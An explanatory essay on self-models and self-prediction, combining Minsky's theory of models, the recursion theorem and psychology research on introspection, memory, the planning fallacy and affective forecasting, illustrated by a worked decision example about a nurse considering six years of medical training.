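# Self-models in humans and machines: self-knowledge, self-prediction and long-term commitments

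## What a self-model is and how it enters a decision to commit

A self-model is an agent's simplified representation of itself, which it can use to answer questions about what it is like and what it would do. People appear to use one when they ask whether they would enjoy a job, stick to a diet or finish a degree. Psychologists study how accurate these representations are, economists study what people lose by misjudging their self-control, and philosophers argue about whether a forecast of one's own free choice is really a forecast. Computer scientists have asked similar questions about machines since the middle of the twentieth century, and some robots and language models now make predictions about themselves that experimenters can check.

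Suppose Ruth, a thirty-year-old nurse, is offered a place to train as a doctor, which takes six years. She knows what the training costs, what doctors earn and how many students drop out. The rest of what she needs to know is about herself, and she can't find it out by trying the six years before she decides. Will she finish? How will she feel in the third year, with exams and night shifts, and how will she feel once she is a doctor? What will she want by then? At thirty-six she may want children or a quieter town, or she may have found out that the part of medicine she liked was the nursing.

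A choice like hers is a long-term commitment: its value depends on what one does and feels long afterwards, and it is hard to undo. A bet on a horse doesn't qualify, because the bettor's later conduct has no effect on the race, and neither does a free gym trial, because anyone can quit. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave learning a trade, raising a child and writing a book as examples in *Long-Range Plans*, a short section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky argued that nobody can simply decide to do such a thing, because over so long a time it will conflict with the person's other ambitions. So people have to ask what they would give up for it, whether they would stay interested and whether their friends would still like them. Minsky thought the hardest question might be how adopting the goal will change the person who adopts it. Ruth faces that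 question because she is trying to predict what she will want after six years of medical school have changed her.

Her forecast of her own behaviour is a self-prediction. The most important one here is about follow-through, which means doing what one has committed to do. The letter p stands for the probability of follow-through.

How good Ruth's forecasts are depends on her self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* notes that philosophers commonly use this term for knowledge of one's particular mental states, such as a belief or a sensation, and only sometimes for knowledge of one's character. Ruth knows her mental states, including her desire to be a doctor. She may lack knowledge of her character, values, emotions and abilities, which the philosopher Quassim Cassam calls substantial self-knowledge in *Knowing Yourself*, a chapter in a 2014 book. Cassam complains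 that philosophers of self-knowledge tend to acknowledge this kind and then change the subject. His example is Peter Carruthers, who grants in a preface that such knowledge is hard to come by and can decide how well a life goes, but says his book is about something else.

Self-knowledge here means true, justified belief about one's own traits, abilities, feelings and likely conduct. Everyone has a self-model, and the more self-knowledge it contains, the better it is. Requiring justification rules out lucky guesses. For example, a man who believes out of vanity that he always finishes what he starts does not have self-knowledge, even if he happens to finish.

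### What makes something a model

*Matter, Mind and Models* (Minsky, 1965) gives the most useful definition of "model" for this purpose. An object A\* is a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A\* to answer the questions about A that interest B. Minsky insisted on including the observer because he thought any definition that ignored the observer's purposes would be circular or rely on vague talk of "essential features". For example, a street map is a model of a city for a taxi driver, but hardly one at all for an engineer looking for a burst water main.

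By the same definition, A\* is a good model for B when its answers to the questions important to B mostly agree with those B would get from A itself. If A is the world, the questions are experiments, and a creature that can predict an experiment's result without performing it has shown some knowledge of the world.

In Ruth's case, A and B are both Ruth, and A\* is whatever in her head produces an answer when she wonders how six years of training would go. A model's quality depends on the question, so her self-model can be excellent on one point and useless on the next. She may know almost to the hour how long she can work without sleep and have no idea whether she would miss the ward. Four decades later, Minsky (2005) kept the definition in *Consciousness*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, and emphasized that a mental model helps to answer "some" questions about a more complex thing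 and may give wrong answers to most others. Good thinking therefore requires both good models and good ways of choosing among them. Among other uses of models, Minsky lists Ruth's, in which a person consults models of her own abilities and dispositions to guess whether she can rely on herself to carry out a plan.

By Minsky's definition, anyone who can answer questions about themselves has a self-model, so it is rather easy to show that people have them. The definition doesn't require the model to occupy a separate part of the brain. Minsky expected no clean boundary between the part of a mind that holds the knowledge and the part that uses it to answer questions, because some of the knowledge is in the process of interpretation. It could still turn out to be false that people consult their self-models before they commit themselves, or that the answers they get are accurate enough to be useful.

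The 1965 paper also separates two levels of question about oneself. A person, M, uses their model of themselves, M\*, to answer ordinary questions, such as how tall they are. Very general questions, such as what kind of thing they are, need a further model, M\*\*, which describes M\*. *Knowing Ourselves*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, gives the example of Mary, who cannot directly examine her entire self and can only summarise what she discovers about her model of it. Similarly, Ruth would use M\* to answer "would I finish?", but "how far should I trust my feeling that I would finish?" is a question about M\* itself. Even if she got the first answer wrong, a correct answer to the second could keep her from acting on the mistake.

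In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2008) uses a similar term, "phenomenal self-model", for the conscious part of a system's representation of itself. His theory of conscious experience uses it to explain the feeling of being someone. A self-model in the sense used here only has to be usable for answering questions about its owner, which may or may not be conscious. Metzinger also cites a walking robot whose self-model is entirely unconscious.

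### Why a machine can hold a model of itself

An old worry is that a self-model is impossible. A complete one would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end, so the machine would have to be larger than itself. Minsky gave two replies in 1965.

The modest reply to the regress is that a self-model doesn't have to be complete. It can leave out nearly everything, including a model of itself, just as a map of England on the wall of a London office doesn't need to show the wall. This reply is enough for humans, who seem to have little trouble with the regress in practice anyway. *Knowing Ourselves* suggests that people who try to follow it from one model to the next get confused and lose track, much as listeners do with "the rat that the cat that the dog worried killed".

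The bolder reply is that even a complete self-model involves no paradox. For any computation, one can build a Turing machine (the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer) that carries it out and also prints a full description of itself. This follows from the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The usual construction has two parts, the first of which stores the text of the second. The second part reads that text, works out from it what the first part must look like, and combines the two into a full description. The program can rebuild this description whenever it needs one, so it never has to store a full copy of itself.

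*Self-Reference and the Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, includes a small program that uses this. Given an empty string of letters, the program outputs 0. Given any other string, it obtains its own description, runs that description on the string minus its first letter, and adds 1 to the result. For "cat", it must calculate what it would do with "at", which requires calculating what it would do with "t", and then with the empty string. The result is 3. The program counts letters entirely by calculating its own behaviour in simpler cases. Minsky described the same possibility when he wrote that a machine could contain an interpreter that uses the internal description to calculate what the machine itself would do under some hypothetical circumstance.

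No machine or mind can analyse each of its steps as it takes them because, as Minsky observed, it would never get past the first. Given enough memory, it can examine a record of an earlier state. Self-prediction is also limited when the prediction can affect the act. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) recalls the classic proof that no program can decide, for every machine, whether that machine will accept a given input. If such a program existed, one could build a machine that runs it on the machine's own description and then does the opposite of what the program predicts. The prediction would be wrong even though it was based on a complete description of the machine. Most people don't automatically do the opposite of what is predicted of them, but they do react to forecasts about themselves, so they face a similar difficulty.

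A person might not be able to use a complete self-model even if they had one. Minsky (2005), in *The Self*, another draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, compares a self-model to a map, which is more useful than a view of the whole landscape because it omits the details that don't matter. A description of every synapse would not help Ruth, who needs a model small enough to consult in an evening.

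### From traits to plans that one drops

Minsky argues that planners need to predict their own behavior, because a plan with many steps is useless to someone who tends to quit halfway. His *Attachments and Goals*, from the same 2005 draft, observes that everyone knows people who make clever plans but rarely carry them out, and attributes this to a poor match between what they will do and their models of what they will do. But a brain with a trillion synapses is so complicated that it is hard to see how anyone could predict what it will do, let alone from inside.

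Minsky thought that people form a self-model by compressing their own behaviour. As they grow up they settle into policies, some so regular that they and their friends notice and name them. "Joan is tidy" summarises a lot of behaviour in three words. These names become the person's self-image. When the person later makes a plan, they use the traits to predict what they would do at each stage, and they discard the plans they would not pursue.

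An example in *Long-Range Plans* illustrates the whole procedure. Someone wants a large, expensive house, but doubts that they could bear to save for years and go without other things. They could become thrifty, but "that's just not the sort of person I am." This one trait leads them to reject both the plan and the idea of changing, without simulating the years of saving or looking at a single house.

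Minsky added that when a prediction based on a trait comes true, people are pleased and train themselves to fit the description even better, so the trait becomes more real over time.

It isn't obvious why people have general traits, such as being tidy about everything rather than tidy about books and careless about cars. *The Self* offers several causes. Some differences are inborn. Others come from what Minsky called the investment principle: once a person has learned one way of doing a job, any other way feels awkward until they have practised it, so they keep using the old way even when the new one is better. People also try to resemble their heroes, and they have a reason to become predictable because their friends need to know what to expect.

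The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubts that traits in the ordinary sense exist. As Cassam reports it, his case rests on experiments in social psychology, above all Stanley Milgram's, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger who answered questions wrongly. Every participant went to at least 300 volts, and 65 per cent went to the maximum of 450. If the situation leads nearly everyone to act the same way, the argument goes, individual character isn't needed to explain what they do. Cassam replies with an invented man named Woody, who files and labels documents at work, folds his clothes at night and fights with his teenagers about their bedrooms. Woody might do any one of these things for some local reason, such as fear of his boss, but fastidiousness explains the whole pattern. Cassam also thinks that a trait includes what a person cares about and what bothers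 them, as well as a disposition to act.

Cassam's reply seems right as far as it goes, but Ruth is using a trait to predict how she will act in medical school, where she has never been, rather than to explain a pattern in settings she already knows. That prediction could fail. "I finish things" may have been true only because somebody on the ward was always waiting for her to finish.

Minsky cites no experiments for this. His argument is about design: an agent that makes long plans, and can't simulate itself in full, must have some shortcut for guessing what it will do. The argument is convincing on the need for a shortcut, but less convincing on the claim that the shortcut consists of traits. Ruth could ask how her last two courses went without thinking of any trait.

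### Several self-models, and a self that resists change

Minsky's partial answer to the problem of new settings was that everyone needs more than one self-model. *The Self* points out that a driver whose car won't start may have to think of it as a set of mechanical parts, an electrical circuit or a device for burning fuel, depending on the symptom. People think of themselves in the same way. Joan, Minsky's recurring example, regards herself as fairly sociable when she is with friends, and as anxious and reclusive among strangers. A single model that covered every side of her life would be too complicated to use.

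The drawback of having many self-models is that they conflict, and some, as Minsky says in *Consciousness*, are "downright wrong". Which one governs a decision depends partly on which is active at the time. *The Self* gives the example of a business self that prefers the profitable option, an ethical self that looks to ideals and a social self that wants to please friends. Minsky argued that horoscopes impress people because anyone with enough self-models will find that almost any statement about their character matches one of them.

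This is a hazard for someone about to commit herself. Suppose Ruth has one picture of herself from school, where she finished everything, and another from two evening courses that she dropped. The first suggests a 70 per cent chance of completing the training, and the second suggests 30 per cent. She formed both honestly. If she decides on the evening after an inspiring open day, she will probably rely on the school picture. *The Self* advises asking which model would best serve one's present purposes, which is dangerous advice if the present purpose is to feel good about saying yes. It is safer to follow the 1965 standard and prefer the model whose predictions have matched what one then did.

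*The Conservative Self*, also in *The Society of Mind*, proposes that one function of the self is to keep people from changing too rapidly. A person who changed their mind too recklessly could never know what they would want next, and a long plan needs something to stop the later self from abandoning it. Minsky attributed much of this stability to what he called self-ideals, the slow-changing standards that people set for themselves. *Ideals* adds that without lasting self-ideals, people could never trust themselves to carry out their own plans.

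People can't simply order themselves to carry on with a task, so they resort to tricks. *The Self* suggests that this is because direct command would be fatal, since a mind in which one part could overrule all the others could also ignore hunger and pain. Minsky's evidence is an anecdote. Bored and sleepy over a problem, he imagined that a rival, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. The angry wish to frustrate Challenger kept him at work for a while, even though the problem was of a kind that had never interested Challenger. To use such tricks, people have to know which ones work on them, so self-control also draws on the self-model.

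Minsky never quite settled how far people should go in keeping themselves from changing. *Long-Range Plans* says that for the most ambitious projects, people may need to make changes they can't reverse. In *Attachments and Goals*, he warned that it would be rash to commit to a long-range plan with no way to back out, and especially dangerous to change oneself in ways that prevent ever changing again. Both passages are sensible, but how much weight to give each depends on how likely one is to finish and what one would lose by stopping, so it helps to have numerical estimates of both.

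### The decision rule

Set the value of the life Ruth would lead if she stayed a nurse at zero. Let B be what she gains, compared with that life, if she starts the training and finishes it. Let L be what she loses if she starts and quits: fees, income, years, and whatever misery led up to quitting. With probability p of finishing, starting is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)L

and this is above zero when

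p > L / (B + L).

Doctors use the same kind of arithmetic to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The rule shows which choice is better for a given p, whether or not people work out a figure for p in their heads.

If B is 100 and L is 60, the threshold is 60/160, or 0.375. Ruth relies on the flattering picture from school, so she believes that p is 0.7, expects 70 − 18 = +52, and accepts the place. If her true p is 0.3, the place is worth 30 − 42 = −12 to her on average. Of ten people in her position, three would finish and gain 100 each, and seven would leave and lose 60 each.

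A wrong self-model leads to a worse choice only when the believed p and the true p lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The expected harm from that choice is the distance from the true p to the threshold, multiplied by B + L. For Ruth that is 0.075 × 160 = 12. When both values lie on the same side, she chooses as she would have with perfect self-knowledge, however large her error.

| Believed p | True p | Choice | Expected result | Cost of the error |
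|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | starts | +4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | starts | −12 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | declines | 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | declines | 0 | 52 |

An error of 0.1 in the third row causes a loss, even though an error of 0.3 in the first row causes none. The table also distinguishes bad self-knowledge from bad luck. Someone with a true p of 0.4 who starts and then quits has lost 60, but perfect self-knowledge would not have prevented the loss, because starting was the better bet. The largest loss in the table falls on a person who underrates herself and stays where she is, and neither she nor anyone else will ever record it as a failure.

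B and L are also forecasts, because they depend on how Ruth will feel and what she will want. Suppose she is right that p is 0.7 but wrong about how much she would like being a doctor, so that B is really 20. The threshold is then 0.75, and starting is worth 14 − 18 = −4. Starting would therefore be a mistake, even if she went on to finish the training as she predicted.

Now suppose the hospital promises to take her back if she leaves, which lowers L to 20. The threshold falls to 20/120, about 0.17. Her belief of 0.7 and her true p of 0.3 are now both above it, and the bet that was worth −12 is worth 30 − 14 = +16. She is just as wrong about herself as before, but her error no longer leads her to the wrong choice. This supports Minsky's warning against plans with no way out.

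His other point, that people have to stop themselves from turning their plans off, matters here because an easy exit may lower p. If Ruth's true p is 0.3, the promise would have to lower it below about 0.07 to leave her worse off than with the hard exit. A colleague whose true p is 0.7 has a much smaller margin. Her training is worth +52 with the hard exit, and less than that with the easy exit if p drops below 0.6. The hospital's promise is therefore safe for Ruth to accept but doubtful for her colleague, and neither can tell which case is hers without a fair idea of her own p.

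## Where people's knowledge of themselves comes from

Ruth can estimate her chance of finishing from introspection, what she sees herself do, what she remembers doing and what other people tell her. Psychologists have tested how good each of these sources is.

### Looking inward

Ruth knows by introspection (attending to her own thoughts and feelings) that the interview makes her nervous, that she has thought about anatomy all week and that she means to finish. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) accepted that people know such things better than any observer does, but argued that people can't observe the processes that produce their judgments and so often don't know why they made a choice.

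Their best-known evidence comes from what looked like a consumer survey. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

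Nisbett and Wilson thought people get such explanations from general theories about what causes what. A guest who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties and checked that her worst enemies weren't there. If so, a stranger should be able to give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long job application in which they varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Women who read the file said how each fact had affected their opinion of her. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect them.

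The readers' reports closely matched the strangers' guesses, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 across the four judgments. When the readers judged the applicant's intelligence, their reports were accurate, correlating 0.94 with the true effects, but the strangers' guesses did just as well at 0.98. When the readers judged how much they liked her, their reports were inaccurate, correlating −0.31 with the true effects.

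The experiment suggests a strict test of introspection. A person has privileged access only if she knows something about herself that an observer with the same record of her behaviour wouldn't know. A correct report isn't enough, because the observer might get it right too.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some of the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision, whereas introspection is about the deciding itself. That is a fair point about the word "introspection", but a cause Ruth doesn't notice could still change her mind.

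The more serious challenge comes from experiments in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Americans made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. For the average participant, the reported and estimated weights correlated 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned more if they were accurate, judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, with correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own test, people therefore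 had some privileged access.

The results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Morris and colleagues showed people the attributes and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing, while Nisbett and Wilson picked influences that hardly anyone would suspect. Ruth can probably say correctly that the salary matters less to her than the work, but she is less likely to notice that she leans towards yes because medicine was the last career she looked into.

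The stocking shoppers and the people choosing homes and films were explaining choices they had just made, whereas Ruth has to predict her own behavior. She can tell by introspection that she intends to finish, but not how long the intention will last.

### Watching what one does

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, he thought people infer their attitudes and emotions partly from their own behaviour and the circumstances around it. When their inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they have to judge themselves as an outsider would. If Ruth can't tell whether she likes studying, she might infer that she does because she spends her days off reading about kidneys.

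People's behavior is especially useful as evidence of their abilities, which introspection hardly reveals. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of only 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their performance. A person usually has to try something to learn how good she is at it, and by then she may already have committed herself.

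The economists Todd and Ralph Stinebrickner tracked this kind of discovery in *A Major in Science?* (2014). They repeatedly asked students at Berea College in Kentucky, from their arrival onwards, how likely they were to end up majoring in each group of subjects and what grades they would expect there. On arrival, students were as open to mathematics and science as to anything else. Many moved away once they realised that their grades would be much lower than they had expected. The main cause was that they were less able in these subjects than they had thought. Unwillingness to work hard mattered much less.

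Berea takes mostly students from poor families, so the numbers who switch subject may differ elsewhere. The students lost fairly little by their mistake, because they could change subject and stay at college. Ruth would lose much more by leaving medical school, so she has reason to try something smaller first, such as an evening course in chemistry. She would learn something about her ability in chemistry, but almost nothing about how she would cope with night shifts as a junior doctor.

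### Remembering what one did

Ruth depends on memory for most of her evidence about her own conduct. Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar (2026), in *Remembering what you did*, propose that people remember their past actions partly by reconstructing them from a generative self-model, which can simulate what the person would probably do in a given situation.

Their example is a search for lost keys. Suppose a man's self-model gives a 60 per cent chance that he left them in the kitchen, 30 per cent for the office and 10 per cent for the bedroom. He also has a hazy memory of seeing them in the bedroom, which he is four times as likely to have if they are there as if they are somewhere else. He therefore multiplies the bedroom's figure by four, which gives 60, 30 and 40. Dividing each by their total of 130 gives about 46 per cent for the kitchen, 23 for the office and 31 for the bedroom, so he looks in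 the kitchen first. If his memory had been clear enough, he would have started with the bedroom. If he finds the keys in his coat, he learns that he sometimes leaves them there, which improves his self-model.

This saves a lot of storage, because a person who knows what she would have done needn't record that she did it. It also helps explain some strange memory errors. Mazor and colleagues describe B.E., a shopkeeper who used to earn extra money by doing stocktakes for other shops. After an operation on a brain aneurysm, he "remembered" recent stocktakes, often in shops where he had never worked. On their account, his damaged memory supplied little information, so his self-model filled the gap with something typical of him. A rival account attributes such false memories to a failure to suppress irrelevant thoughts, and we can't tell from a case like B.E.'s which account is right.

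Experiments with healthy people give a cleaner test. In *I would not have done that* (2026), Sawa, Cremer and colleagues had people search a grid for hidden black squares while trying not to touch white ones. After three more rounds on other grids, the researchers showed them the solution to the first grid and offered up to $2 for repeating their original guesses, including the mistakes. The 300 people had originally touched 13.8 white squares on average, but touched only 8.6 when they tried to repeat their guesses, typically just over two minutes later. Many knew they had left out some mistakes, but even those who believed they had matched their original number fell short by almost five mistakes.

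People might have done this because they forgot some of their guesses, good and bad alike. Sawa and colleagues therefore ran a second game, in which forgetting couldn't reduce the number of choices. In it, 100 people chose one of three boxes on each of 60 turns, hoping to find gems, and then tried to repeat their choices. They correctly repeated 70 per cent of their winning choices and 63 per cent of their losing ones. In a third experiment, another 100 people correctly repeated 69 and 62 per cent respectively, and were more confident when they correctly recalled a win than a loss.

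One of the three positions never contained gems, and players gradually learned to avoid it. When they later forgot a winning choice, they had two wrong boxes to pick from, so random guessing among those would have led them to the empty position half the time. They picked it 40 per cent of the time in one experiment and 38 per cent in the other. They seem to have remembered avoiding that position before they had any reason to. The researchers suggest that people sometimes answer "what did I do?" by making the decision again using what they know now.

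The same bias appears over longer periods and with more at stake than in the computer game, where the gap was a modest seven percentage points and nobody's view of themselves depended on it. Mazor and colleagues report an experiment in which people took an intelligence test and tried months later to recall their answers. They remembered being more accurate than they had been, and some remembered giving correct answers to questions they had never seen.

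So people's self-models supply part of the memory they use to check those self-models. Suppose Ruth has started ten long projects and finished three. She thinks of herself as someone who finishes things, so she remembers all three successes but only three of the seven projects she dropped. She now recalls finishing three out of six. Although she has consulted her record honestly, her estimate has risen from 30 to 50 per cent, above the 37.5 per cent at which starting the training looks worthwhile. Her belief that she finishes things also looks better supported than before.

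The man with the lost keys has some protection from this circle, because the keys are in one place and he will probably find them. Someone who has forgotten a guitar course gets no similar correction. People can even lose track of having changed. In an experiment by Bem and Keith McConnell that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students wrote an essay against their own view, changed their opinion, and then reported that they had held the new opinion a week earlier. The best remedy is a record that the self-model can't change, such as a transcript, a bank statement or an old diary.

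### What other people can see

A friend also remembers what Ruth did, without relying on Ruth's self-model. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, the psychologist Simine Vazire (2010) predicted that people would judge their own traits better than others do when the traits are hard to observe, such as anxiety, and that others would judge better when a trait is highly desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence. In the study, 165 people rated themselves, four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them, and all 165 then took a set of behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, friends were the best judges of intellect, and all three groups of raters did about equally well on extraversion.

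Vanity only partly explains why people misjudge their own intelligence and looks. In a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire notes that close friends and relatives often rated a person even more favourably on these traits than the person did. But they gave higher ratings to people who really were smarter or better looking, while self-ratings had almost no relation to how smart or good-looking people actually were.

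Two measures help separate these errors. Overconfidence is the amount by which the predicted success rate exceeds the actual one. Discrimination is how well predictions separate the cases that will succeed from those that will fail, whatever the average prediction. The friends and relatives in Vazire's study were too generous but had good discrimination.

Other studies have mostly found that outsiders predict a person's behaviour at least as well as the person does. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes a 1996 experiment in which, in nearly every comparison, acquaintances predicted a person's behaviour in the laboratory better than the person did. The largest summary, Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones's meta-analysis *An Other Perspective on Personality* (2010), covered more than 44,000 people. It found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted academic and job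 performance better than self-ratings did.

These studies are about traits, but Ruth wants a forecast. The psychologists Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross studied something closer to her problem: who could best predict how long a relationship would last. According to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997), they asked 74 students who were dating, along with the students' roommates and parents, to judge the relationship and predict its future. They checked the outcomes after six months and again a year later. The students were the most optimistic and the least accurate, while the roommates were the most accurate, followed by the parents.

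In their full 1999 paper, MacDonald and Ross found that students' ratings of the quality of their relationship predicted whether it would survive the year better than the ratings of roommates or parents did. Although the students had the best information, their forecasts of whether the relationship would last were the least accurate. Asking students how good their relationship was therefore worked better than asking them whether it would last. The sample was small, and a student romance is a lesser commitment than marriage, but Ruth could try the same thing. How much she says she enjoys studying may be a better guide to whether she will finish than her own prediction.

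### Why people make an exception of themselves

The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared people's predictions about themselves with their predictions about others. In one experiment in *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000), students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity drive, and how many of their peers would. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports the results alongside those of two similar experiments.

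| Act | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

Students overestimated their own likelihood of buying a daffodil by 40 percentage points and their peers' by 13. Even if every buyer had predicted buying one, only 43 of every 83 students who said they would, or about half, would have done so.

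Dunning reports that in a study of voting, people were barely better than peers at distinguishing who would vote from who wouldn't, even setting aside any overoptimism on average. Their predictions about themselves correlated 0.51 with what they did, and predictions by peers who had read five facts about them correlated 0.48.

Dunning's explanation is that people understand how circumstances affect behaviour but don't apply this understanding to themselves. In one experiment, students predicted that being in a group of three would reduce the rate at which other people helped pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle from 72 to 50 per cent, but put their own chance of helping at about 90 per cent either way. The group actually reduced helping from 50 to 23 per cent. This tendency may be partly cultural. Among children at a summer school in Mallorca, those from individualist countries such as Britain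 gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while those from countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted.

People make a similar exception for their plans. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to expect a task to take less time than it does, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 56. Even their estimates for if everything went as badly as it possibly could averaged only 49 days.

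When Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, people mostly described how the work would go and rarely mentioned how earlier work had gone. When reminded of past delays, they blamed unusual causes, such as a broken computer. Observers used the past more and overestimated how long others would take. People stopped underestimating their own times when the researchers had them connect their past experience to the task at hand, but not when they only remembered it.

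### When to use base rates and when to ask a friend

A base rate is the proportion of people in a similar position who succeed. People often know it but ignore it when predicting their own future. Macmillan Learning describes a survey of 137 people applying for marriage licences. They correctly estimated that half of marriages end in divorce, but most put their own chance of divorce at zero.

Dunning advises people to ask what others are likely to do, or to let someone who knows them a little make the prediction. These methods address different problems. A base rate corrects overconfidence, even if nobody knows Ruth well. But it gives the same prediction for everyone in the group, and she has to choose the right group. The completion rate for all medical students may be a poor guide for people who start at thirty with a career to go back to.

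A friend can help judge whether Ruth is more or less likely to finish than the rest of that group. The friend should have seen her in similar conditions, such as during her nursing exams. The friend should also have nothing to gain from the answer, so a colleague who would miss her on the ward is a poor choice.

Suppose that half of the nurses who start the training finish it. Ruth's firm intention to finish should hardly change that figure for her, because nearly everyone who starts intends to finish, including those who quit. Now suppose an old classmate says that Ruth loses interest once something stops being new. If nurses who go on to quit are twice as likely as those who finish to have a friend say this about them, her odds of finishing fall from 1:1 to 1:2. That is a 33 per cent chance, below her threshold of 37.5 per cent. She should decline the place unless she has evidence of her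 own that she differs from the people who quit.

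## Predicting how one will feel and what one will want

Ruth has to predict how she would feel and what she would want after each choice, as well as her chance of finishing. Psychologists use the term "affective forecast" for a prediction of how one will feel after an event.

### How people forecast a feeling

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who did much of the early research, described how people usually predict their feelings in *Prospection* (2007). People imagine the event, notice how the image makes them feel, and treat that feeling as a preview of the real one. Then they correct for ways the future will differ from the present. For example, Ruth pictures her first day as a doctor and feels proud, but expects to feel a little less proud on the day because she will be tired by then.

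Each step can go wrong. The image contains little besides the event, so Ruth's image leaves out the paperwork, the parking and whatever else will be on her mind that day. Psychologists call this focalism. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Wilson and colleagues asked college football fans how a win or a loss would affect their happiness. The fans overestimated the effect, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Fans who first considered what else would occupy them afterwards still overestimated the effect, but by less.

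People's reactions to an imagined future event also depend on the state they are in now. A hungry shopper buys too much for next week because the food appeals to them now. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin use the term "projection bias" for people's tendency to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones.

In the last step, the correction, people usually allow too little for adaptation, the fading of their response to a change in their life. They get used to a higher salary. They also recover from losing a job, partly by finding reasons why it was never right for them, and they don't foresee this recovery. Gilbert and colleagues called this oversight "immune neglect" because the mind's defences, like the body's immune system, work unnoticed.

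Their 1998 paper of that name reported six studies. In one, assistant professors predicted that getting or missing tenure would affect their happiness for years, but former assistant professors who had missed it were about as happy as those who had got it. This study compared one group's forecasts with another group's feelings, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. Levine and colleagues calculated that people in five of the six studies overestimated their reactions by between 0.46 and 1.06 standard deviations, a medium to large error, and that the error in the other study was close to zero.

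### What the experiments measured

Levine and colleagues thought that much of the error came from the questions. Researchers typically asked people to imagine an event and say how happy they would feel "in general" some time later. Once it had happened, they asked the same people how happy they felt in general, without mentioning the event. Someone who has just imagined an election win may take the first question to be about the win, but later take the second to be about life as a whole.

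To test this, Levine and colleagues asked 394 students with a preferred candidate how happy they would feel if Barack Obama won the 2008 US presidential election. Their forecasts were about the same whether the question was about their happiness in general or about the result. A few days after Obama won, the researchers asked some students how happy they were in general. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, had overestimated how unhappy they would be by 1.44 standard deviations, and Obama's supporters had overestimated how happy they would be by 0.48. Other students said how happy they felt about Obama's victory. Among them, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings almost exactly, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. Forecasts correlated 0.89 with feelings about the result but only 0.30 with happiness in general.

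In a separate sample, 75 to 81 per cent of people who answered the general question said they thought it was about the result. Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. The average overestimate was 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, 0.37 when they asked about the event after a delay, and zero when they asked about the event immediately.

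Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out studies that contradicted it, miscoded others and pooled conditions designed to have opposite effects. With their corrections, the second figure rose to 0.53 and the third to between 0.35 and 0.50. Levine, Lench and colleagues rejected most of the corrections in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). They pointed out that even with most of the corrections applied, the error was still largest for general feelings after a delay.

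In a new experiment in their reply, people read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, giving an average forecast of 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the whole article and gave average ratings of 4.33 when asked immediately, 3.41 after answering two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and 2.93 after watching a neutral two-minute video. The forecasts were fairly close to how people felt on finishing the article, but much too high for how they felt two minutes later.

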